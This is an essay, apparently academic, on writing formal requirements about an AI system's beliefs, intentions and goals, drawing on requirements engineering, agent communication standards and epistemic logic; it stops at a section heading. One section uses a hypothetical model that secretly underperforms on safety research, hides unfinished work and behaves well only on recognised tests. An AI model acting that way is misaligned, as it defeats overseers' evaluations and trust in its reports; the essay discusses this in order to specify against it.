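# Specifying an AI system's beliefs, intentions and goals in formal requirements

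## What it takes for a formal specification to refer to something

A formal specification is a description of what a system must do, written in a language with exact rules, usually some kind of mathematical logic. Engineers write specifications this way so that they can check a design by proof, where testing would cover only some of the cases. They have used the method on railway signals, processors and cryptographic code. Some researchers would like to extend it to properties of AI systems such as honesty. Developers already ask for honesty in prose: Anthropic sets out "high standards of honesty" for its Claude models in the document it calls their constitution, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "truthful" and "non-deceptive" among the qualities it covers. A formal counterpart needs a formula, and an obvious candidate is this one, the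 sincerity requirement:

*always: Asserts(p) implies Believes(p)*

A specification might require that, at every moment and for every statement p, if the system asserts p, then it believes p. A system could meet this requirement and still be wrong about many things, because its beliefs could be false.

The logic is easy, but it is harder to say what "Asserts" and "Believes" refer to. An engineer can probably find a tolerable rule for "Asserts" by requiring that the system's output contain a sentence stating p, outside any quotation or piece of fiction. It is much less clear what inside a system such as a neural network would make "Believes(p)" true.

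Software engineers asked how a formal term refers to something in the world long before anyone asked this about terms for beliefs. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is supposed to achieve, has a fairly developed answer. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked it out in the 1990s, using lifts, turnstiles and warehouses as examples.

### The machine and its environment

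Jackson and Zave distinguish between the machine and the environment. The machine is what the developers build, a computer with their program on it. The environment is the part of the world where people will notice and judge the machine's effects. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift controller, whose environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

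Some phenomena belong to both the machine and the world outside it. When the controller switches on the motor, a single event takes place in both the program and the motor, which Jackson calls a shared phenomenon. Other phenomena are private to one side. For example, the machine has no record of a passenger who gives up waiting and walks away, and the position of the read-write heads on the controller's disk drive makes no difference to anyone in the lobby.

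A requirement, on this account, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. Zave puts the point bluntly in describing "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", the paper Zave and Jackson published in 1997: as far as requirements go, the environment "is the only thing". But a machine touches only the shared phenomena, and customers mostly care about private ones further off. The environment's own regularities have to carry the effect the rest of the way. Jackson writes the relation as

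*E, S ⊢ R*

R is the requirement. E collects the assertions about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do at the boundary, in terms of shared phenomena only. The sign ⊢ means "entails", so R can be deduced from E and S without further knowledge of the environment. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives an example in which S requires that traffic lights never show green in two crossing directions at once, and R is that crossing cars do not collide. Deducing R from S also requires an E stating that drivers obey the lights and that their brakes work.

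In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) derive a complete specification for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The machine receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, but none when the visitor enters, so entering is private to the environment. The machine also can't make anyone pay, since it can only lock and unlock the barrier.

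E comes from investigating the mechanism. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. If the machine alternates unlock and lock signals, starting with an unlock, a push can happen only after an unlock and before the next lock. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. S therefore requires, roughly, that the machine alternate its signals in this way, never unlock the barrier while the number of pushes equals the number of coins, and, if the barrier is unlocked when the two numbers become equal, lock it within 760 milliseconds. Then entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, so the requirement is met.

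That is a proof, or close to one, and it depends on E. If two children can squeeze through on one push, the software may fully satisfy S while the zoo loses money.

Jackson also gives an example of a requirement that is easy to write formally but impossible to implement. Suppose the customer wants the lift to cancel a request whenever the passenger who made it gets out early. This takes only a line or two to formalize, but a conventional lift can't tell which passenger pressed which button, so no controller could comply. The sincerity requirement also takes only a line to write, but that doesn't show that a machine could satisfy it.

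### Designations, definitions and a warehouse

The terms in E, S and R must have definite meanings. Jackson requires every description to rest on ground terms, which fix the relation between the description and what it describes. Someone describing family relationships may want to use "uncle", "niece" and "second cousin", but needs only "male", "female" and "parent" as ground terms, since the others can be defined from these.

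A ground term gets its meaning from a designation. Jackson's example is

*Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y*

The formal term is on the left, and the recognition rule on the right tells people in ordinary language how to identify the phenomenon. The rule says "genetic" because "x is the mother of y" would leave readers unsure whether to count stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "natural mother" would leave surrogacy open. Jackson concedes that even the careful version may fail one day, if genetic engineering lets one child inherit from several mothers. A rule only has to be good enough for the system's purpose and working life. For example, "b is a bird" is adequate for a children's zoo but inadequate for a system used to study evolution.

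Some ordinary words fail even this relaxed standard. Jackson rejects "flight" as a ground term, though anyone building software for an airline would expect it to be one. Is a cancelled flight a flight? Can one flight have two legs, flown by different planes? Can two planes fly the same busy shuttle flight at the same time? If the people who use the word all day have no settled answers, it does not pick out things that observers can reliably count. Jackson calls it a serious mistake to suppose that a noun must name a recognisable phenomenon because people find it convenient in conversation.

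The airline can still capture part of what people wanted from "flight". Planes, take-offs and landings are all easy to recognise, so Jackson designates those and then defines a "trip" as a take-off of some plane together with that plane's next landing. In the 1997 paper's terms, as reproduced on the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, a designation is an informal description of what an atomic formal term means in the environment, whereas a definition is a formal description that uses terms already designated or defined. The definition of "trip" is therefore shorthand and adds no new link to the world.

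The difference sounds pedantic until one counts widgets. Jackson's warehouse begins with one designation:

*WidgetMvmt(t, e, m) ≅ e is an event, at time t, in which m widgets enter or leave the warehouse*

Here m is positive when widgets arrive and negative when they leave. Jackson then defines ExpectedWidgetStock(t, s) to mean that s is the sum of all the movements m before time t. If 100 widgets arrive in an empty warehouse, then 30 leave, then another 20 leave, the expected stock is 50. Nobody has to check the shelves to know this, and no count of the widgets there could refute it, because "expected stock" is only a name for the sum of the movements.

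To talk about what is actually on the shelves, Jackson needs a second designation:

*WidgetStock(t, s) ≅ at time t the number of widgets in the warehouse is s*

Now it is possible to claim something that might be false:

*for all t and s: WidgetStock(t, s) ⇔ ExpectedWidgetStock(t, s)*

Under this assertion, stock changes only through recorded movements, so nobody steals widgets and none appear from nowhere. If a clerk counts 47, three fewer than expected, the assertion is false, but the count does not falsify the definition of expected stock. An engineer who had *defined* the stock as the sum of the movements could not even state that three widgets were missing.

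An engineer can make the same mistake with belief by defining "Believes(p)" as "the system answers yes when someone asks it whether p". The sincerity requirement now has a clear meaning and a straightforward test, but the test only compares two kinds of output with each other. The definition hides a further claim, that answering yes goes along with believing p in the sense the engineer first had in mind. There may be no other sense worth having, but that is open to dispute, and the definition builds it in without an argument.

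Jackson illustrates the harm of confusing two such things with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a lamp on the control panel indicated that a relief valve was shut when it was open. The lamp was required to show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut, but it actually followed the current in the electromagnet that operated the valve. The President's Commission that investigated the accident described the lamp as showing only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, and found that this added to the operators' confusion. The plant had installed the lamp because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the lamp could not detect a valve that was stuck open.

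Jackson blames the lack of an explicit designation for "ValveShut". This is a little hard to accept, since presumably everyone at the plant knew what a shut valve was. The bigger problem seems to have been an unwritten, unchecked assumption that the valve is shut whenever the magnet's current indicates it should be. Writing out the designation would at least have put the valve's position and the magnet's current side by side. Engineers could then, in principle, have checked the assumption by fitting a position sensor to the valve.

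Jackson draws two more consequences that will matter for belief. First, every recognition rule has some error, and the claim that a system satisfies its requirements can be no more accurate than the rules behind its terms, however rigorous the proof. Second, readers who are given no designations guess what a term means, test the guess against the sentences that use the term, and adjust it until those sentences are true. Jackson regards this as a disaster, because a reader who meets a false assertion will adjust the meaning instead of objecting. Some philosophers of science, who do not regard it as a disaster, think that theoretical terms get their meaning in much this way, from the theory around them.

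*Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research in the field, still cites Zave and Jackson for the rule that terms in requirements should relate to the reality in which the system will operate.

### Where a machine's private states belong

In 2000 Jackson and Zave, with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter, condensed the account into "A reference model for requirements and specifications". The model has five parts: knowledge of the world (W, which corresponds to Jackson's E), requirements (R), the specification (S), the program (P) and the programming platform it runs on (M). It classifies phenomena by whether the environment or the system controls them and whether they are visible to the other. This classification determines which terms may appear in each part.

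| Phenomena | At the turnstile | Terms may occur in |
|---|---|---|
| Environment controls, hidden from the machine | a visitor enters | W, R |
| Environment controls, visible to the machine | a coin, a push | W, R, S, P, M |
| Machine controls, visible to the environment | a lock or unlock signal | W, R, S, P, M |
| Machine controls, hidden from the environment | a counter in the program's memory | P, M |

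The specification may use only the two middle rows, so that the customer's engineers can reason about the zoo without reading code and the programmers can write code without visiting the zoo. The bottom row concerns only the programmers. Jackson and Zave had already remarked in passing in the 1995 paper, as something obvious, that machine phenomena which are not shared are "of no interest in requirements or specifications".

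The sincerity requirement is malformed by that rule. It can refer to assertions, because the machine controls them and the environment can see them. But a belief, if it is a state inside the machine, belongs in the bottom row with the counter. Jackson might well reply that the customer never cared about the machine's beliefs and wanted users not to be misled, which is a condition on the environment. Designers of agent communication standards, the conventions by which software agents exchange messages, had a similar dispute.

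A team can get round the rule while keeping to Jackson's terms, because the boundary between machine and environment is relative. Jackson notes that for developers of an operating system's kernel, the rest of the same computer is environment, because it is given and the kernel is what they have to build. A team building a monitor for an existing neural network could treat the network the same way. The network's inner states would then count as private phenomena of the environment, like a visitor entering the zoo, and requirements may concern those. *Requirements reference models revisited* criticises models of this family for offering no framework for systems that engineers develop in layers, and a monitor wrapped around a network is a simple layered system.

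Requirements sometimes include mental terms when the mind is a person's. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde discusses an automatic handbrake that should release if and only if the driver wants to start. No sensor detects what the driver wants, so the design relies on a chain of equivalences: the driver wants to start exactly when the accelerator is down, the accelerator is down exactly when the engine speed rises, and the brake comes off exactly when the engine speed rises. Every link is open to question. A driver may press the pedal without wanting to start. On a hot day, the air conditioning can raise the engine speed when nobody is pressing the pedal, and this releases the brake. Van Lamsweerde's suggested repairs include a dedicated button and a spoken command, which are both more reliable signs of what the driver wants. They work because people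 already know, independently of the design, what it means for a driver to want to start, and can ask the driver if in doubt.

### What changes with a neural network

Jackson assumed that the informal part of the problem lay outside the machine. People may dispute whether one car "hit" another in a traffic incident, but not whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to settle that. The rest of the computer is just as unambiguous. When a manual describes an instruction as setting register R1 to the value in register R5, programmers know what that means. In Jackson's view, engineers had already made the computer's phenomena reliable, and the remaining work concerned the world outside it.

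A neural network is a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs on some measure, and no programmer chooses them individually. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. In a language model, which is a network that produces text, the activations change with every word.

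By Jackson's standard all of this is formal already, because anyone with access to the network can read each weight and activation exactly. In ordinary software, though, the private states usually have an assigned meaning as well. A variable called "balance" holds an account balance because a programmer decided that it should and wrote the code to keep it so. Nobody decided what the four-thousandth activation in a network's twentieth layer should mean, and no part of the network's exact description is labelled "belief" or "goal". The informality that Jackson found in the environment therefore also appears inside the machine, in descriptions of its numbers as beliefs or goals.

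One tool for working on that level is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "true" or "false", from a network's activations. They might run many statements through the network, record the activations for each, and fit a probe that separates the true statements from the false. Anyone can then compute the probe's reading, a number, for a new statement, which makes it look like a promising recognition rule. To use it as one, however, researchers need a linking assumption that the reading is present exactly when the system has the belief in question. This assumption has the same form as the warehouse assertion, with the reading in place of the expected stock, but it is less obvious what would correspond to counting the widgets.

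The definitions of mental terms here are provisional, and none implies that the system is conscious. A system has a *belief* when it takes something to be true and that state guides what it does. A navigation system that believes a bridge is closed should route cars around it and report the closure when asked.

An *intention* is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, not one it merely foresees. For example, a system that shortens a medical leaflet may foresee that a few readers will misunderstand the shorter version. It intends the misunderstanding only if it left things out to cause that misunderstanding. The leaflet can be identical in both cases, so a ban on intended deception is harder to write down than a ban on false sentences.

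A *goal* is an outcome or quantity that a system's choices tend to bring about or increase across changing circumstances. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense because its moves still tend towards a win when the opponent, the opening or the time limit changes. One game would be weak evidence of that goal, since a single sequence of moves is consistent with many goals.

As designations, these glosses are about as good as "x is the mother of y", and probably worse. They give a competent speaker the idea, but no rule for telling whether the phenomenon is present, and they raise questions similar to those that made "flight" inadequate. Suppose a language model says that a bridge is safe when asked in English and unsafe when asked in French. Does it have one belief, two, or none? If it plans a lorry's route over the bridge while telling the driver to avoid it, does the plan or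 the warning count as its belief? Does a belief last from one conversation to the next, given that the weights stay the same but the activations do not?

Jackson defined "flight" in terms of take-offs and landings, which everyone could recognise. Researchers do not agree on what could play the same role for belief, intention and goal. Some would use only the system's outward behaviour, either to define the mental terms or to replace them. Others look to data structures in a program or patterns in a network's activations. Some doubt that such terms need to be grounded one at a time.

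## The view that specifications should mention only observable conduct

The easiest way to handle "Believes(p)" is to leave it out. On this view, a specification should mention only what someone outside the system can observe: its messages, its actions and their effects. An engineer who wants an honest system should work out what honesty was supposed to achieve and require that instead. Jackson's rule that a specification may use only shared phenomena supports this view, but the best evidence for it comes from engineers who did the opposite and wrote belief into a standard.

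### A standard that required sincerity

In the 1990s several groups wanted software agents from different companies to interact. An agent is a program that acts with some independence for a user or a firm, for instance by finding a supplier and agreeing a price. The agents needed a common language, and its designers borrowed from speech-act theory, the part of the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as an action, usually one meant to change what the hearer thinks or does. Each message therefore carried its content and a label for the kind of act it performed, such as "inform" or "request".

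KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of research funded by the US defence department. Its basic message is *tell*. Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin proposed conditions for sending it, and *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives them in symbols. Before a sender S tells a receiver R that X, S must believe X and know that R wants to know that S believes it, so an agent that follows these conditions can't volunteer information.

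Labrou and Finin deliberately gave no theory of what believing is, so in Jackson's terms "believes" had neither a designation nor a definition. In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, they describe giving up a formal semantics for belief in exchange for a language that does not depend on any one theory of agents. As a result, if A tells B that X, and then tells B that X implies Y, B cannot infer that A believes Y, because no rule requires agents to believe the consequences of their beliefs.

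Arcol, which France Télécom developed in the early 1990s for conversations between a program and a human user, did give belief and intention a logic. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, an association of companies and universities, based its own language, FIPA ACL, on Arcol. In its library of message types, FIPA (2000) defines "inform", sent by agent i to agent j with content φ, as follows:

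*precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)*

*intended effect: Bⱼφ*

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j already believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j leans one way without being sure. So i may inform j that it is raining only if i believes it is raining and does not believe that j already has a view. If the message works, j also comes to believe that it is raining. Bᵢφ, the sincerity condition, applies the sincerity requirement from the previous section to a single type of message.

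FIPA requires any agent that implements "inform" to follow the definition. An agent that receives the message is then entitled to believe that the sender believes φ, but whether it believes φ itself depends on how far it trusts the sender.

### Testing an agent against the standard

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge states the conformance-testing problem, which is to determine whether a program respects a communication language's stated semantics whenever it uses the language. Checking that messages have the right format is trivial. For "inform", the tester must also show that the program believes φ every time it sends φ. This would be ordinary program verification if "believes φ" referred to a property of programs, but Wooldridge observed that nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's mental states to a program.

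Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old software component inside a wrapper that lets it exchange KQML or FIPA messages. Suppose the component is a stock-control program that informs a customer's agent that there are forty pumps in the warehouse. Even with all the code, a tester could not prove that the message is sincere, because there is no definition of when a stock-control program believes something.

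A second obstacle is logical. Wooldridge first set out the problem in a 1998 conference paper, *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. According to an unsigned online summary of the paper, conformance to FIPA's semantics is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. For two simpler frameworks, which tie the meaning of messages to program states, the problem is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a tester who has found a violation can confirm it quickly, but no known method can always quickly establish that there are none. The summary is inconsistent about whether "verifiable" means that some algorithm exists or that a fast one does, and the two simpler frameworks would probably count as verifiable only if a slow algorithm is enough.

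Engineers still prove things about particular programs despite the undecidability result. Henry Rice proved in 1953 only that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs in general compute. Engineers cannot verify compliance with FIPA's "inform" because they have no statement about the program to prove. Wooldridge's own remedy was to replace belief with a notion of knowledge defined from a program's states.

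### Singh's argument

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, rejected mental terms as the basis of a standard. He argues from an example in which one imaginary agent, Avi, sends another, Bob, the message inform(raining).

On this view, a standard is useless unless it lets someone find out which agent broke the rules when an exchange between two companies' agents goes wrong. Under Arcol or FIPA ACL, Avi broke the rules if it did not believe that it was raining, so a tester must be able to tell from Avi's design and surroundings whether it believed this.

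The string "raining" in a data structure named *beliefs* is neither necessary nor sufficient for saying that an agent believes it is raining. Most practical agents have no such structure, so a tester who required one would have to conclude that most agents believe nothing. Two agents could also have identical *beliefs* structures and behave quite differently, because the rest of their code differs. If one closes the windows when "raining" appears in the structure and the other never reads it, the structure's name is a poor reason to say that both believe it is raining.

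Singh argues that if the tester stops relying on the data structure, anyone can claim anything about Avi's beliefs. Avi's maker will claim that Avi believed it was raining, Bob's maker will deny it, and neither can prove the other wrong. Compliance then depends only on how the maker documents the design, so a programmer could establish compliance by adding the comment "This program is correct" to the code.

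Conduct rules out some attributions, perhaps a lot of them, so "anyone can claim anything" seems too strong. If Avi shuts the windows and moves the picnic indoors, it is hard to maintain that Avi believes the day is dry. But a standard needs different testers to reach the same verdict on the same agent, and no procedure in the 1990s guaranteed that. Singh's more careful version of the claim, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, is that current theories do not uniquely determine an agent's beliefs and intentions even for someone who knows exactly how it works. The developers of a large language model, who can read every weight, are in much the same position.

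Singh also thought that Arcol's conditions were bad rules for commerce, whether or not anyone could test them. A language that assumes sincerity is no use for negotiation. The precondition would also forbid Avi from closing a deal by repeating "Okay, so the price is $5", because Avi believes that Bob already knows the price.

Some researchers kept belief in their specifications. In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings say that the charge of unverifiability can be contested, but they don't contest it there. They drop the condition that blocks Avi's "Okay" and keep the sender's belief in φ. They put sincerity and trustworthiness in a separate layer of assumptions, which a designer can relax for agents that don't cooperate. With these assumptions, they prove that the contract net protocol, a common bidding procedure, always terminates.

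This is a decent defence of belief as a tool for designers, who can use it to work out what agents of a certain kind would do. But it doesn't help a tester find out whether Avi is an agent of that kind. Singh doesn't object to designers using mental terms, but does object to making them the test of compliance.

### Commitments in place of beliefs

At an auction, raising your hand counts as making a bid, whatever you had in mind. Singh wanted messages between agents to work in the same way. The basic notion is a social commitment:

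*C(x, y, G, p)*

In this notation, x is committed to y that p, and G is the group or institution whose conventions apply. When Avi sends Bob the message inform(raining), Avi becomes committed to Bob that it is raining. An observer who sees the messages can keep a list of these commitments and check them against events. The observer doesn't need to inspect Avi's internal workings, which also suits companies that want to keep their code secret.

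The sincerity requirement can be rewritten in this style, beginning with

*always: Asserts(x, y, p) implies C(x, y, G, p)*

By itself this achieves nothing, because no system can violate it. Under the conventions of G, asserting p simply *is* taking on the commitment. The requirement needs a further line about what happens when a commitment fails, for example:

*always: if C(x, y, G, p) and the agreed check finds p false, then x sends y a correction within time d*

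Singh accepts that agents will break commitments and uses "metacommitments", commitments about other commitments, to specify what an agent owes when it breaks one. The correction rule is a metacommitment. Its terms have fairly good recognition rules, because a message log shows what x asserted and whether x corrected it, a clock measures d, and G specifies the check.

But it is a different requirement. The possible cases when Avi sends inform(raining) are:

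| | It is raining | It is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Avi believes it is raining | sincere, commitment holds | sincere, commitment fails |
| Avi believes it is dry | insincere, commitment holds | insincere, commitment fails |

The sincerity requirement depends on whether Avi believes its report, while the commitment depends on whether the report is true. If Avi's rain sensor is stuck, Avi owes Bob a correction for an honest mistake. If Avi lies to keep Bob at home and a shower happens to arrive, Avi owes nothing. Bob may well prefer this arrangement, since he mostly wants to know whether to take an umbrella, but it enforces accuracy rather than the sincerity the engineer asked for.

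Singh tries to keep some requirement of sincerity. In the formal semantics, an agent x that informs another agent of p takes on an additional commitment, that x believes p. An observer could test this commitment only by inferring x's beliefs from its other messages and actions, which Singh concedes is unreliable without strong assumptions about how x works. The commitment is therefore unusable in open systems, where many different developers build the agents.

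Elsewhere Singh defines sincerity by observable conduct, requiring a seller's agent to quote the same price to every buyer who asks within a set period. The rule is useful, and buyers would probably prefer it to a certificate about the seller's beliefs. But it treats "sincere" as meaning "consistent", the kind of definition that caused trouble in Jackson's warehouse, so a seller that gives every buyer the same false delivery date would count as sincere.

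Agents built on language models have renewed interest in this debate. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a proposal for communication between people's personal agents, repeats Singh's criticism that no third party could verify the mental semantics. It also lists recent systems that use commitments again, for example as certificates that record what an agent has committed to.

### Requirements on effects

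A specification can apply the same policy to actions as well as messages. The best-known current version is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In Jackson's notation, the world model is E, and the safety specification, despite its name, is closer to R than to S.

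A safety specification for a system that runs a chemical plant might limit the concentration of chlorine at the perimeter fence. There are good rules for recognizing what "chlorine", "concentration" and "fence" refer to, and chemists know a lot about how the gas spreads. The specification does not mention what the system believes about chlorine or what it wants.

This approach relies mostly on the world model, which is harder to build for some jobs than for others. The chemical plant is a favourable case. A system that gives people advice affects the world mainly through what they come to believe, so a specification against misleading them needs a term for the readers' beliefs. These are easier to check than the system's beliefs, because an investigator can ask readers what they took the advice to mean. Van Lamsweerde's handbrake example similarly relied on what the driver wants. But a proof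 would also need a model that predicts how readers will interpret any text the system might write, and no such model exists.

Engineers can set a more modest requirement without a world model by limiting a measured difference in conduct. Suppose a developer suspects that its model does worse work on safety research without saying so. The developer gives the model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items under the first description and 16% under the second.

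Many people would want to forbid this with a sentence such as "the model must not intentionally underperform on safety research". A requirement on conduct could instead say

*over the matched tasks in T: |c − s| ≤ 2 percentage points*

where s is the average share of graded items that the model completes under the safety framing, c is the share under the capabilities framing, and T is a stated set of tasks. The two-point limit, like the scores, is only for illustration. With a gap of six points, the model fails. An engineer can reach that verdict without deciding whether the model intended anything, and two engineers with the same tasks and the same grading rules should agree on it.

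A model could satisfy the requirement by dropping to 10% on both kinds of task, so the engineer should add a minimum for c. An open refusal may be the right response to some tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, so the requirement should exclude tasks the model openly declines. The engineer can also express a ban on hiding poor work at least partly in terms of conduct, by requiring that the model's report list every item it left unfinished and that a second engineer be able to reproduce any obstacle it gives as the reason.

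Even after the repairs, the requirement does not identify the cause of the gap. The model might hold back to slow the research down, or it might have no such aim and have simply picked up a habit of giving up early whenever a task raises moral questions. Both would produce the same gap but need different fixes. More training on the tasks in T might cure the habit, but a model that wants to slow the research might learn to work properly on tasks that look like those in T and hold back elsewhere.

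### What conduct leaves out

One objection to the view is that a specification limited to observable conduct cannot ban deception as such. Deception is usually defined as trying to get someone to believe what the deceiver believes to be false, so it depends on the deceiver's beliefs and aims. Two systems could produce the same shortened medical leaflet, only one of them in order to mislead. A specification that mentions only the leaflet and its readers can forbid the readers' misunderstanding, but it has to treat both systems alike.

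The other objection is that "always" in a requirement covers every future occasion, while testers observe only some of them. A gap of zero on the tasks in T doesn't establish that the gap will be zero on next year's tasks. Mental terms are attractive partly because they seem to cover the unobserved cases. Someone who knew that a model aimed to obstruct safety research could predict trouble on tasks that nobody had yet written. But that prediction is only as reliable as the attribution of the aim, and there are proofs that an agent's conduct does not always determine its beliefs.

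Defenders of the view can reply that a strong enough requirement on effects makes the motive irrelevant. Sometimes this is plainly right. If a bank lets a purchasing agent spend at most £100 and the limit works, the agent cannot lose the bank more than £100 by spending, whatever it is trying to do. Similarly, the proof for the zoo's turnstile does not assume that visitors are honest, so it also holds for visitors who want to get in free.

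In both cases the guarantee covers everything the system or the visitor can do. A motive affects which available action an agent picks, so if every available action is acceptable, the motive makes no difference to whether the requirement holds. This works only if the requirement includes all the effects that people care about and the assumptions about the world stay true even if the agent tries to make them false. The turnstile proof fails if a visitor can tamper with the damper that slows the barrier, and the spending limit fails if the agent can talk a clerk into raising it.

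When the evidence is a sample of conduct, testers again have a reason to care why the model behaved well. Testers who find no gap on a thousand tasks are assuming that the model will treat the next one the same way. A model that works properly only when it recognises a test would break that assumption.

Motive also matters where nobody can check the effects in time. Suppose a government asks a system which of two sites is safer for storing nuclear waste, and the correct answer won't be clear for three hundred years. The system is committed to its answer in Singh's sense, but if the answer is wrong, nobody will find out in time to correct the mistake. The government would therefore want to know whether the system believes its answer.

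## The view that belief can be defined from a program's own states

Singh wanted standards to do without belief, but other computer scientists tried to define belief for programs in a way that anyone with the code could apply. They arrived at two definitions. One depends on what a program's state rules out, and the other on a list of beliefs that the program keeps.

### Knowledge as what a state rules out

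In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi describe agents and their surroundings as an interpreted system. Each agent has a local state, which is all the information it has at that moment. For a program, Wooldridge takes this to be its current position in the code together with the values of its variables. A global state consists of every agent's local state plus the state of the environment. The definition of knowledge is then:

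*agent i knows p in global state g if and only if p is true in every possible global state in which i's local state is the same as in g*

Logicians write "agent i knows p" as Kᵢp. Suppose a garden agent has a moisture sensor and stores only the latest reading. There are three possible global states, each written (weather, sensor), and the third occurs when a sprinkler is on.

| Actual state | Possible states with the same reading | Does the agent know whether it is raining? |
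|---|---|---|
| (rain, wet) | (rain, wet), (dry, wet) | No |
| (dry, dry) | (dry, dry) | Yes, it knows that it is not raining |
| (dry, wet) | (rain, wet), (dry, wet) | No |

This agent never knows that it is raining, even when it is. If the owner removes the sprinkler, (dry, wet) is no longer possible, and the agent, though unchanged, knows that it is raining when its sensor is wet. If a neighbour then installs a sprinkler close to the fence, the agent loses that knowledge again.

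In Jackson's terms, "knows" is a defined term that rests on two descriptions. One covers the program's states, which the programmer can describe exactly. The other covers which states of the world can occur alongside them, and is part of E, the assertions about the environment. An engineer who leaves the sprinkler out of E will prove that the agent knows things it doesn't know.

Wooldridge used this definition to replace the sincerity condition for "inform":

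*if i sends inform(p) to j, then Kᵢp*

The statement p need not appear in any database. Wooldridge calls this kind of semantics grounded, because it interprets every term in program states, and a tester can check the rule by ordinary program proof.

Wooldridge's demonstration program begins by setting x to 5. Its next line jumps over an instruction to announce that x is not 5, so it never sends that false message. It then promises not to announce "x is greater than 6" until x is 7, repeatedly adds 1 to x, and makes the announcement once x has passed 6. The value of x is part of the program's local state, so it is the same in all the global states that the program cannot tell apart. The program therefore always knows the value of x, and every message it sends meets its condition.

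The garden agent is a harder case because rain isn't one of its variables. If it sends inform(raining) whenever the sensor is wet, it conforms to the rule in a garden without a sprinkler but breaks it in a garden with one, even on days when it is raining.

### Why this is too strong for belief

On this definition, an agent cannot know anything false. It knows only what is true in every global state that shares its local state, and the actual global state is always one of these. An agent that mistakes sprinkler water for rain has made an honest mistake, but the logic can express only that it doesn't know that it is raining. A rule that requires Kp for every assertion p therefore forbids honest mistakes as well as lies, although the sincerity requirement was meant to forbid only lies.

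A designer can allow for false beliefs by letting the agent disregard some states. If the garden agent disregards (dry, wet), then it believes that it is raining whenever it gets a wet reading, and this belief is false when the sprinkler is on. But somebody has to decide which states the program disregards, because nothing in its code settles that. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, raise this problem for standard logics of belief. These logics use an accessibility relation, which links each state to the states that the agent treats as possible. A tester would have to extract that relation from the program, and it is usually unclear what in the program corresponds to it.

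Another difficulty is logical omniscience. If p is true in all the states an agent can't tell apart, so is everything that follows from p. The agent therefore knows every consequence of what it knows, and every mathematical truth, since those hold in all states. As Alechina and Logan observe, this amounts to assuming that deliberation takes no time. By this definition, a program that stores a 600-digit number already knows the number's prime factors, though finding them might take a computer centuries. If the program announced a random number as a factor and happened to be right, it would conform to Wooldridge's rule, because the rule requires only that mathematical statements be true.

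Alechina and Logan give a stranger example, in which only one global state fits an agent's local state and the system is deterministic, so that global state has a single successor. The agent then "knows" everything that will be true in the next state, including facts about distant parts of the system that it has no means of working out. They conclude that this notion of knowledge is not properly grounded in the agent, even though it starts from the agent's local state.

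Fagin and colleagues knew about omniscience and offered repairs. One repair attaches to each state a set of statements that the agent is "aware" of, and counts a known statement as explicit knowledge only if it is in that set. This keeps the prime factors out of the agent's explicit knowledge, but an engineer needs a rule for finding the awareness set in a real program.

The same problem arises with goals. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), a page from an online survey of agent theories, describes logics in which an agent's goals are whatever is true in all the worlds where things go as it wants. In these logics, if going to the dentist necessarily hurts, an agent with the goal of going also has the goal of being in pain. Such a logic can't separate what an agent intends from what it merely foresees, a distinction that a ban on intended deception would need.

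### A language model's local state

To apply the definition to a language model, engineers might take its local state to be the context, meaning all the text in front of it, with the weights held fixed. The model then knows p only if p is true in every possible situation where exactly that text could occur. People can type "it is raining" on a dry day, so a user's message gives the model almost no knowledge of the weather. Yet the model knows every theorem, because theorems are true in every situation. If the context contains an encrypted message and its key, the model also knows what the message says, whether or not the network can decrypt it.

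Letting the weights vary makes the definition attribute more knowledge to the model, which is not obviously an improvement. Different training text would usually have produced different weights, so the exact weights carry a lot of information about the training text. The model would then count as knowing many facts about that text, including some that no prompt could elicit.

Using the network's full set of activations as the local state, instead of the text, does not change what counts as the model's knowledge. The context and weights determine the activations, and the text can be recovered from the activations at the network's input, which encode the words as numbers. Two situations therefore share all their activations exactly when they share their text. To get something closer to belief, an engineer would have to select some part or summary of the activations, and the definition gives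 no guidance about which.

### Programs that keep a list of beliefs

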